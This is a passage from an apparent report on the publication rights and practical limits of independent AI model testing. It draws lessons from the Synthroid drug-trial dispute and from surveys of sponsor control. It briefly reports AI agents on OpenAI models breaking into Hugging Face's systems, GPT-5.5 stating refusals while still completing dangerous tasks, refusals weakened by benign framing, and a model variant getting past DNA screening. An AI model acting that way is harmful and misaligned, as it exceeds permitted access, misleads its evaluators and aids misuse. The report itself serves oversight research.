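The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Knoll that the company had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid and had not disclosed Dong's results. According to the Pink Sheet's *Knoll/UCSF agreement allows publication of Synthroid study*, the agency also blamed the paper's withdrawal on pressure from Knoll. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and *JAMA* published it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged.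 In August the Daily Bruin (1997) reported that Knoll had reached a tentative settlement with people seeking redress.

Rennie was not neutral, since he worked at UCSF and was a deputy editor of the journal that had lost the paper. He conceded that the study was imperfect because individual patients' levels of thyrotropin, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, differed even though the averages were similar. Some of the company's objections may have had merit, but other scientists could not compare them with the authors' account while the paper was blocked.

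Rennie argued that the university should have backed its researchers at once, or asked a court to rule on whether the clause was reasonable. UCSF faced a similar dispute a few years later over an experimental AIDS vaccine, Remune. The researchers refused to let the sponsor, Immune Response, insert its own statistical analysis, and published their negative findings. The company filed a $7 million legal action in September 2000, and the dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract permitted publication.

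### How often sponsors hold these rights

The Synthroid paper's delay was extreme. In the same issue of *JAMA*, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of about 2,100 life scientists at American universities, which Rennie summarises. Almost 20 per cent said they had delayed publishing their results by more than six months. Of these 410 scientists, 28 per cent (about 5 per cent of everyone surveyed) said that one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. The figures do not show whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay. Blumenthal and colleagues concluded that withholding was not widespread, but Rennie was less reassured.

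Universities reported few serious breaches. In the US General Accounting Office's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, 8.8 per cent of 160 institutions knew of a sponsor that had delayed publication beyond the institution's limits in the previous three years. That is probably an undercount, because a researcher who gives in to a sponsor has little reason to tell the administration.

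In 2004 Michelle Mello and colleagues asked administrators at all 122 accredited American medical schools which contract terms they would accept, and 107 replied. ScienceBlog's *Survey of academic medical centers' standards for clinical-trial agreements with industry* (2005), which carries a Harvard press release on the study, reports that 93 per cent would not let a sponsor block publication of results. Nearly all would let a sponsor review a manuscript, and the most widely accepted limit on that review was 60 days.

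The schools disagreed much more about subtler forms of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript and limit the academics to suggesting revisions. About 41 per cent would let it bar researchers from sharing data with third parties after the trial, and 24 per cent would let it insert its own statistical analysis, the demand at issue in the Remune dispute. Mello and colleagues warned that sponsors could "forum shop" for permissive schools. In a separate survey of 884 clinical researchers, Mello, Studdert and Clarridge found that a relatively large proportion would accept considerable sponsor control over how results were shared, so a researcher's own willingness to sign is a poor safeguard.

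The terms administrators say they would accept may differ from those researchers sign, so several groups have read trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to ethics committees before enrolling patients. The largest such study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts.

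That 86 per cent includes both vetoes and review rights. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count them separately, but the wording was too ambiguous. In an earlier Danish study, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues judged that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

In the newest protocol study, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021), Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. In 30 of the trials the sponsor could review publications, in 21 it could delay them, and in 13 the researchers had to comply with its comments. None of the consent forms for the 30 trials with restrictions mentioned the restrictions.

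| Study | Trials approved | Protocols counted | With publication constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 1994–95 | 44 industry-initiated | 40 (91%) |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 2004 | 44 industry-initiated | 41 (93%) |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 2000–03 | 456 that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 2012–13 | 32 fully funded by industry | 29 (91%) |

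The share hardly changed in almost twenty years, although the samples differ and Gøtzsche worked on both Danish studies. Some of the constraints counted are harmless, such as a simple right to comment. Consent clauses like Dong's still appear. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, a more recent protocol for a trial of donor tissue injected into damaged spinal discs, forbids investigators to publish without the sponsor's written consent.

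It is much harder to show how many papers the clauses have stopped. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 61 per cent of the trials with constraints eventually reached a journal, against 72 per cent of those without. But only 39 trials had no constraints, and most of those had academic sponsors, so the gap could easily come from chance or from other differences between the trials. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the researchers whether a company had interfered, and say they cannot estimate the effect.

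Sponsors can also influence a paper without a veto. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, a study of 69 trials, the sponsor had co-authors on 56 of the papers, while an explicit right of approval was its route of influence in only three.

### What the remedies achieved

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tightened its rules on researchers' access to data and control over publication. Its later guidance advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or their ability to analyse it and publish independently. An editor can refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled the authors' right to publish.

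The rules had little immediate effect on contracts. Schulman, Seils and colleagues interviewed medical school officials between November 2001 and January 2002, only months after the change, for *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements* (2002). The median school secured authors' access to all the data in only 1 per cent of its agreements for trials at several centres, according to Duke Health. Some officials doubted that they could ever negotiate better terms. One said her institution was "just a small medical school", according to *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE*.

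Editors also cannot act on a clause they do not know about. Kasenda and colleagues could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and the papers for 197 of them did not mention the agreement. In another 25 papers, the authors' statement suggested they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction. Kasenda and colleagues propose requiring every protocol to document the publication agreement.

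A second remedy is trial registration, in which a trial's design is entered in a public database before the trial starts. Psychiatric News (2005) reported that journals and drug companies had agreed to register all drug trials beyond the first phase of human testing. Anyone can then compare a published paper with the original plan and see which registered trials never produced a paper. A sponsor can still suppress the results, but it is harder to hide that the trial took place.

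Registration has not ensured prompt publication. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues followed 4,347 registered trials completed between 2007 and 2010 at 51 American academic institutions. Applied Clinical Trials reports that researchers published 1,245 of them within two years and posted results on the public register for 547. Companies are not solely responsible, since university investigators also leave papers unwritten. In *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*, cancer specialists described insufficient resources, limited motivation and poor collaboration with partners. Competition also seems to delay reporting. Citeline, which sells data on clinical trials, describes a study of more than 147,000 trials in which sponsors became less likely to report results on time as competition increased.

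The third remedy is for universities to set their own limits, which take effect before anyone signs a contract. Johns Hopkins University (2025) treats a delay of more than 120 days for a sponsor's patent filing as a publication restriction. It also warns staff about "hide-the-ball" clauses, including definitions of confidential information that cover the university's own data or results, as Dong's contract did.

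Central review, which might have caught Dong's clause, is now common. In *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials*, 88 per cent of the 376 investigators with signed industry contracts said that their institution reviewed the contracts for all their trials, but 56 per cent said that all their contracts had restrictive confidentiality clauses. A confidentiality clause doesn't necessarily block a paper, but central review hasn't removed restrictive language. No study cited here compares similar universities with and without limits, so the case for limits rests mainly on disputes like Dong's.

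### Where the comparison with AI testing holds and where it fails

AI developers have much the same incentives as sponsors of medical research, since a company about to launch a product or sell a business has reason to delay bad news. They can also shop around among universities, nonprofits and consulting firms. The definition of confidential information matters as much in an AI contract as it did in Dong's. A developer publishes its own account of a test and may hold the raw results, so it could, like Boots, give its interpretation while the researcher has to keep quiet. That risk is an inference from the Synthroid case, and AI evaluators have not reported it.

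The biggest difference between medical research and AI testing is time. Dong's study took about two and a half years, so a 60-day review would have added little. The Spanish team's test of o3-mini took nine days, and the same review would have lasted more than six times as long as the test. A clause that medical schools consider generous could delay an AI researcher's paper until after the developer has replaced the model.

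A tested AI model may change or disappear before launch, which makes a suppressed result harder to recover than in drug research. A levothyroxine tablet has a fixed formula, and any other laboratory could have bought the four products and repeated Dong's comparison. But if a flaw survives in the public model, other groups can look for it within days of the launch, without a clinic or patients. Suppression would therefore work best for findings that depend on special access, such as access to a version without safeguards.

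Drug trials also have a legal framework that AI testing mostly lacks. An ethics committee must approve a trial and keeps its protocol, which made it possible for outsiders to study publication clauses. Paludan-Müller and colleagues still had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, and could not share their detailed data. The FDA could also act against Knoll for misleading promotion, and it put pressure on the company shortly before the company relented. A researcher whose AI paper is blocked has no regulator with equivalent powers, and no public register that would show a result is missing.

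Medical research involves patients, which creates a moral argument for publication that is mostly absent from AI testing. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, researchers have a duty to make the results of research on human subjects public, but most model tests have no human subjects. Medicine also offers less guidance on dangerous findings, because publishing that two thyroid pills are equivalent does not help anybody cause harm.

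Johns Hopkins counts a ban on publishing when a study ends early as a restriction. This is sensible because the sponsor could stop 23 of the 42 Danish trials at any time without giving a reason. The same precaution applies directly to AI testing, where a developer can end a test simply by switching off access. A university contract should therefore let the researcher publish whatever the team had found by then and report that the developer ended the test early.

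## When to decline, and other ways for a university group to test a model

Some developers will not change their terms however long the university negotiates. The researcher then has to accept the terms, decline the offer or study the model some other way. The choice depends on what the researcher needs from the test. Terms that suit a nonprofit trying to get a flaw fixed can be useless to a doctoral student who needs a publishable paper.

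### Grounds for declining

A developer's right to approve publication is the clearest reason to decline. Stanford's and MIT's rules forbid accepting such a term, but at a university with looser rules the researcher may have to decide alone. Even a developer that seldom uses the right is most likely to use it when the results are bad, as Betty Dong found with her consent clause.

A redaction right is easier to accept, provided the researcher can tell readers about the redactions. Otherwise readers will take the published version for the whole study. If a peer reviewer asks whether the paper omits any results, a researcher who has promised not to disclose the redactions must break the contract, mislead the reviewer or withdraw the paper.

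A student's thesis should not depend on the results of a confidential test. Even if the developer intends to approve the paper, the student's funding could run out during a delay of a few months. The developer could also end the test early, and a publication clause would not supply the missing data. A student can still take part if the thesis would be complete without the test.

Exclusivity terms that bar a university group from working with two companies at once would severely limit research that compares different companies' models. Developers have discussed such terms for embedded evaluators. Researchers should also learn the main terms before they sign any NDA that covers the negotiations, or they may be unable to explain publicly why they declined.

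### The case for accepting imperfect terms

The best argument for accepting poor terms is that the developer can fix a flaw before the public encounters it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a model. A researcher who waits for the launch can report the same flaw, but by then people are using the model. Outsiders also find things that developers miss. OpenAI and Anthropic said that government researchers who tested their models found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities and attack techniques (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

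Access also gives outsiders knowledge they could not get from a public model. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood Research investigated. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reported. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, but they stood by their findings. If they had refused to work under redaction, there would probably have been no independent account from inside the company.

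These benefits go mostly to the public and the developer. A university researcher earns little credit for a flaw that someone else fixed privately, so the case for accepting is strongest for a group with permanent staff, other papers under way and a serious risk to investigate. Such a group could reasonably accept a long delay, or heavy redactions if it can disclose that they were made. A developer's right to approve publication is harder to justify, even given these benefits, because the researcher cannot warn anyone if the developer decides not to fix the flaw.

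### Dependence on the next invitation

An evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to avoid annoying the developer, even if the contract gives it full control of the report. Without being threatened or writing anything false, it can call a problem "moderate" when it might have written "serious", or put the problem in an appendix.

Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that, without agreed standards, developers could control the access evaluators depend on and so gain leverage over what evaluators report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He was explaining why evaluators have to work so quickly, so his remark is better evidence of the companies' power over contracts than over findings.

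According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products gave it reason to keep relations "cordial". METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It also disclosed that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked from a research centre that hosts some of them.

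An incentive does not prove that anyone softened a finding, but the Hugging Face investigation comes closer to showing an effect. METR and Redwood said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The worry they described was about outside evaluation in general, not their own next invitation, but either worry could lead an evaluator to soften the wording.

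Evaluators also depend on a company's employees, who often know where the problems are. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of three employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, outside evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff than their contracts suggest.

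University researchers have some protection because the developer does not pay their salaries. But Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that laboratories with direct connections to AI companies were doing much of the academic research on those companies' models. A professor whose laboratory relies on free computing or early access has much the same incentive as METR.

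#### How much the remedies help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. METR's statement lets readers treat its praise of a company with some caution, though they still cannot tell which sentences the incentive affected. But organisations can leave out awkward facts. When Accenture and Anthropic announced their embedded evaluation partnership, Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that their press releases did not address the potential conflict.

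Using several evaluators, as the September open letter asked, makes it riskier for any of them to soften a finding, because another may report the problem in full. This works less well if the developer chooses all of them. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Klyman and colleagues' proposal, published another in September 2026 for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators and assign them to audits. A developer could then not reward a lenient auditor with the next job.

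With independent funding, a group's payment would no longer depend on its findings. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. Since the Forum belongs to the developers, somebody else would need to decide who gets the grants. Funding also would not solve the access problem, as METR's disclosure shows. A university group is better protected if it has research it can publish whether or not the developer invites it back.

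### Other ways to test a model

A group that declines an offer, or never receives one, has several alternatives. There is little record of universities using government institutes, secondments or shared methods, so those entries are partly inferred from how others work.

| Route | Access | Timing | Freedom to publish | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model under ordinary terms of use | Same as any customer | After release | Full, with no developer approval | Account ban; possible legal claims |
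| Public model with a safe harbour | Same, with limited exemptions from the terms | After release | Full, perhaps after a delay for repairs | Lower, but only for the developer's own systems |
| Government institute | Often deeper than a customer's | Before and after release | The institute decides | Low if the researcher keeps to its rules |
| Secondment to a nonprofit evaluator | Up to nearly an employee's | Before release | Depends on the nonprofit's contract | Mainly breach of confidentiality |
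| Methods that others run | None needed | Method ready in advance; results at or after release | Full for the method; others control the results | Very low |

#### The public model and safe harbours

Testing the public model gives a researcher the most freedom to publish. The findings arrive after people have started using the model, and the researcher usually cannot access the version without safeguards. But other groups can check the paper more easily because they can run the same test, at least until the developer updates the model.

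The legal risk comes mainly from the terms of use, which often forbid the prompts a safety test needs. Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers for Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) and found that none comprehensively protected outside researchers. Leading companies' terms prohibited safety research, which exposed researchers to bans or even legal action. Klyman and colleagues' 2024 proposal also warned of possible liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. OpenAI's filter blocked many of the Spanish team's prompts even though the team had permission, and an ordinary account sending the same prompts could look like an attacker's.

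A safe harbour is a promise not to pursue researchers who follow stated rules. In the United States, protection in 2026 is patchy. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, told Johnson that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

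HackerOne launched an AI safe harbour in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). These promises cover only AI systems the company owns or controls. A researcher who tests a model inside another firm's product would need to check that both firms had agreed.

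The developers' own policies don't clearly cover all academic testing. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks to coordinate the timing. But it defines good-faith research as testing for the sole purpose of finding a reportable vulnerability, using only the steps needed to prove that one exists. A study of how often a model gives bad medical advice would not clearly qualify. OpenAI pays for reports of some safety problems, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, its public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The programme also requires that the behaviour be reproducible at least half the time, which would rule out a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred attempts, even though a scientist might care a great deal about it.

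*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review on the blog of the security project Disclose.io, found that none of the ten measures, four of which have become law, makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. The review also argues that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests from legitimate researchers. It presents this as an inference, since developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. For now, the safest course is to ask the developer for written permission before sending large numbers of forbidden prompts.

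#### Working through another institution

Government institutes can see models that most universities cannot. The American centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A university researcher who joined an institute temporarily would work under the government's agreement with the developer, and the institute would decide what to publish. An institute's priorities can also change with the government. For example, the American centre has renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's directives.

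A researcher seconded to a nonprofit could get better publication terms than a university would get as a newcomer. METR and Apollo, for example, can comment publicly on redactions. However, the nonprofit would probably own the report, and confidentiality could prevent the researcher from discussing the work with university colleagues. Before starting, the researcher should ask for written permission to turn part of the work into a journal paper, and to be named as an author. Secondment probably suits a professor on sabbatical better than a student halfway through a thesis.

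A group can also build a test for others to run, which the field badly needs. Anka Reuel told NPR that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to know whether test results apply outside the specific settings tested. University groups can study both problems on public models and publish everything they learn. OpenAI also brings in outsiders to review how it evaluates and interprets risk, so a group with good methods may be useful to a developer without running the tests itself.

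The weakness of this approach is that somebody else controls the results. A developer might run the test badly, or publish only a flattering score. The group can reduce the first risk with clear instructions and a worked example on a public model. It can also give some questions only to an evaluator it trusts, so that developers cannot train on them. This route is probably best for doctoral students, because the method paper does not depend on access to an unreleased model.

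### What laws and codes require

No American law yet requires an outsider to test a model before release, but Illinois has moved in that direction. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting in 2028. The audit covers compliance with the law's safety and transparency rules and does not have to include testing a model.

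California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require them to hire any, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties under the Illinois law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state passed the law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

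The Illinois auditor gets some of the protections that evaluators want. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit and cannot tie payment to the results. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, which might exclude a university that holds shares in the developer. But the auditor has no right to publish. The developer can impose confidentiality, forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer publishes the report, with its own redactions, within 30 days. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for them allow, so readers should learn that something is missing.

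Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies can use the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories are exempt from the evaluation requirement if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards, but must follow strict confidentiality rules.

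The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) protects publication mainly for tests of released models. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. The Code sets no such limit for evaluation before release, so an NDA could still keep a pre-release result out of a journal.

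The Illinois Act offers outside testers even less protection if they speak out. Its whistleblower rules cover only a developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, not auditors or university researchers. The state must also set up a channel for the public to report such incidents, but it is meant for actual harm, loss of control that injures someone and a few other serious events. An alarming test result would not normally qualify.

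## Testing a model in days: what fits and what does not

A short testing window limits how much researchers can find, and therefore how much they can publish, whatever their contract allows. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess the model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, then received only four business days, spread over six calendar days, according to an AEF-1 disclosure reported by NPR. SecureBio said in the disclosure that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

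Other known testing periods are not much longer. SecureBio had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The Spanish universities tested o3-mini over nine days. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI models can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice and that he expects the problem to get worse. Notice may come before access, so evaluators may spend part of that time preparing.

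These are only the disclosed windows, and only one of them involved universities. Charnock and colleagues add that some recent evaluations have lasted longer, though they still describe the usual window as days rather than weeks.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice uses the same figure as AEF-1, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. They read this as a minimum for developers that sign, and as of January 2026 they knew of no company that had given outsiders more. They say developers resist long windows because these can delay a release and take staff to oversee. The model may also change a good deal over those 20 days, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that the public never uses.

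### What fits in a week

A test fits into a short window if the evaluator built it beforehand and can run it with little human attention. Question-and-answer benchmarks fit best. SecureBio ran four of them on GPT-5.5, including one with 322 questions on practical virology, and ran each at least ten times. It also ran two sets of agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps, for example to design a protein. Three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours talking with the model. The Spanish team could send more than 10,000 prompts in nine days because its tool already existed.

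Much of the work academics most want to do does not fit into a short test. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build software tailored to the model or rerun failed tests. These evaluators can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. The lack of time for new methods is a bigger problem for university groups than for nonprofits, because papers are often accepted for their new methods. Studies with human participants are the hardest to fit in, since the group has to recruit and train people before it can measure anything.

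Attempts to break a model's safeguards only partly fit into a few days. A tester can try a few tricks in an afternoon, but a determined attacker has months. SecureBio found that it could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals by presenting a request as benign. It did not test this systematically, and wrote that it was therefore uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

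### What uses up the window

Developers normally set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on public models can prevent evaluators from collecting enough data for statistically significant results. An evaluator with early access may get a higher limit, but should ask what it is before planning the test.

Refusals also waste runs. OpenAI turned off its biological content filter for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, but the model still declined many of the protein design tasks. SecureBio ran those tasks at least 20 times on GPT-5.5, compared with 10 times on other models, and still found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few runs without refusals.

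Interface faults are most disruptive in long tasks. If a connection drops during a single question, the software can resend the question, but if it drops 110 minutes into a two-hour agent task, the researchers may lose the whole run. They also have to distinguish these faults from the model's own errors, or they will record an outage as a failure by the model.

A model update can set testing back more than all of these. SecureBio received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within the eight days and ran its knowledge benchmarks on the later one. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had several checkpoints and reported results for the one it understood to represent the launch version. Researchers cannot safely pool runs from different checkpoints, so an update on the fourth day may force them to choose between complete results on an old version and partial results on the new one.

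University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board for tests that involve human subjects, though most model tests don't. SecureBio, for example, compares models with human experts who answered the same questions, and a university group that collected such scores itself would be doing human-subjects research. Many boards meet about once a month, so a group that applies on the day of the invitation could easily miss the testing window.

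Contract review can take as long. An American researcher waited 18 days without getting an answer about an AI workspace, three times as long as SecureBio had access to Astra.

### A worked example of run time

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A group has 100 agent tasks, wants to run each one five times, and expects a run to take two hours:

100 tasks × 5 runs × 2 hours = 1,000 agent-hours

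If the developer allows 20 runs in parallel, the test takes 50 hours, or just over two days of continuous running. If it allows five, the test takes 200 hours, or more than eight days. SecureBio had six calendar days with Astra, or 144 hours. At five parallel runs, the group would finish only 360 of its 500 runs in that time, even if the software ran continuously without problems.

If one run in ten fails near the end because of an interface fault, repeating those 50 runs takes another 100 agent-hours, which is five hours with 20 parallel runs and 20 hours with five. If the developer instead replaces the checkpoint halfway through the six days, a group with 20 parallel runs can start again and still finish, but a group with five has time for only 180 runs on the new version.

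Staff time can be a tighter limit than computing. If a researcher needs ten minutes to read the record of one run, 500 records take 83 hours, which would occupy more than two and a half people full time for four eight-hour days. Automated grading saves most of this time, but SecureBio's results show why somebody should read at least a sample. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it could not help with a task and then completed part or all of it. On one protein design task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still scored points, so a program that counted refusal statements would have recorded a perfect safety result.

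### How precise the results can be

Even a test that runs without trouble may give only a rough answer. If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a success rate of 50 per cent on 50 tasks, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 64 per cent. On 200 tasks the margin is 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

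The formula fails when the model never does what the researchers are looking for, because *p* is then zero and so is the margin. Statisticians instead use the rule of thumb that after *n* independent attempts with no dangerous result, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Independent tasks | Margin at a 50% success rate | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
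| 50 | ±14 points | about 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | about 3% |
| 200 | ±7 points | about 1.5% |
| 500 | ±4 points | about 0.6% |

The bottom row does not apply to the 500 runs in the worked example, because five attempts at the same task are not five independent tasks. If the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others, the margin stays at 10 points despite the repeats. If the outcomes of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to about 167 independent ones (500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), and the margin is just under 8 points. In that case, the group would have used five times as much computing to reduce the margin by about 2 points.

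A group that is short of time should therefore run every task once before repeating any. In the example, this takes 200 agent-hours, or 40 hours with five parallel runs, and gives the group some usable results even if the developer shortens the testing window or changes the model. Repeats are still worth doing afterwards, since they show whether the model solves a task reliably or succeeded by chance.

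Readers can also misinterpret a margin of error. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on its virology test, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin presumably reflects how little the score varied when the model took the same test again. The uncertainty from the choice of the 322 questions could be up to about 5.5 points. The 0.3-point margin is therefore useful for comparing two models on those questions, but much less useful for predicting how the model would do on other virology questions.

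Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Charnock and colleagues point to log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word or word fragment. With these, an evaluator can estimate how often the model would pick each answer to a multiple-choice question without asking it dozens of times. Log-probabilities help less with a two-hour agent task, where success depends on thousands of such choices. More documents from the developer may not help, because evaluators are unlikely to have time to read and use them in a short window.

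### Preparing before the invitation

Most of the work that can be done early does not involve a confidential model. Of this work, agreeing on a standing contract for publication terms saves the most calendar time. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations too. But a standing contract covers only the kinds of access the lawyers foresaw. If the developer offers a version without safeguards and the contract mentions only the ordinary one, the lawyers have to negotiate again.

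A group can ask its ethics board in advance to approve a general protocol, such as one for recruiting biologists to answer benchmark questions. Boards approve particular procedures, so a change in who takes part or what they see may need an amendment. Collecting the human scores before the testing window opens is better still, since they do not depend on the model.

The group should build its test software on public models and rehearse the whole test, including the grading. A rehearsal shows how long a run takes and which tasks tend to trigger refusals, but not how the new model will behave. An unreleased model may need different settings to perform at its best, and a test that worked well on its predecessor may be too easy. OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the strongest performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Before testing begins, a university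 group could ask the developer for the same kind of advice, the rate limit, any plans to update the checkpoint, and a contact who can fix connection problems on weekends.

A pre-registered plan is a dated description of the tests and analysis that researchers deposit before they see any results. It stops them from running ten analyses in a hurry and reporting the most striking one. It should also specify what happens if the developer updates the model. A public plan could reveal a confidential test or leak the questions to developers, so the researchers may have to deposit it privately and release it with the paper. Something the plan did not cover will probably go wrong, and the researchers then have to report where they departed from it.

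The plan also needs a rule for what to drop first, because testers are unlikely to make that decision well when they are tired and short of time. The choice is hard even for specialists. Attendees at a meeting described by the UK AI Security Institute included what evaluators should prioritise in their list of open questions.

A university group short of time can reasonably drop repeated runs first, then comparisons with public models, which it can run at any time, and then any test that would work equally well on the released model. It should drop tests that need special access, such as a version without safeguards, last, because it may never have that access again. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol followed a similar order, although SecureBio did not give time as the reason. It measured the model's abilities before release with the content filters off, and tested the safeguards only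 after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations. The model refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent for the best models. The drawback of this order is that some customers already had the model when SecureBio measured its refusal rate.

### How to tell when a short test is being over-read

A short test is much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If a researcher confirms that a model wrote working instructions for an attack, the model can do it, however short the test was. If the researcher finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the test may have been too small, too easy or aimed at the wrong thing. Charnock and colleagues call a missed danger a false negative. Short tests can also exaggerate a danger if nobody has time to rerun a surprising result.

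Readers should look first for the number of independent attempts. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of attempts, 50 attempts would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and 200 would miss it about 13 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent rate matters for a product with millions of users, especially since an attacker can keep asking.

Readers also need to know which version the evaluators tested. The variant of GPT-5.6 Sol that found a way past DNA screening had no safeguards, and the safeguarded launch candidate refused the same task outright. An evaluator with access only to the launch candidate could have truthfully reported that the model gave no help, and a careless reader could have concluded that it was incapable of the task.

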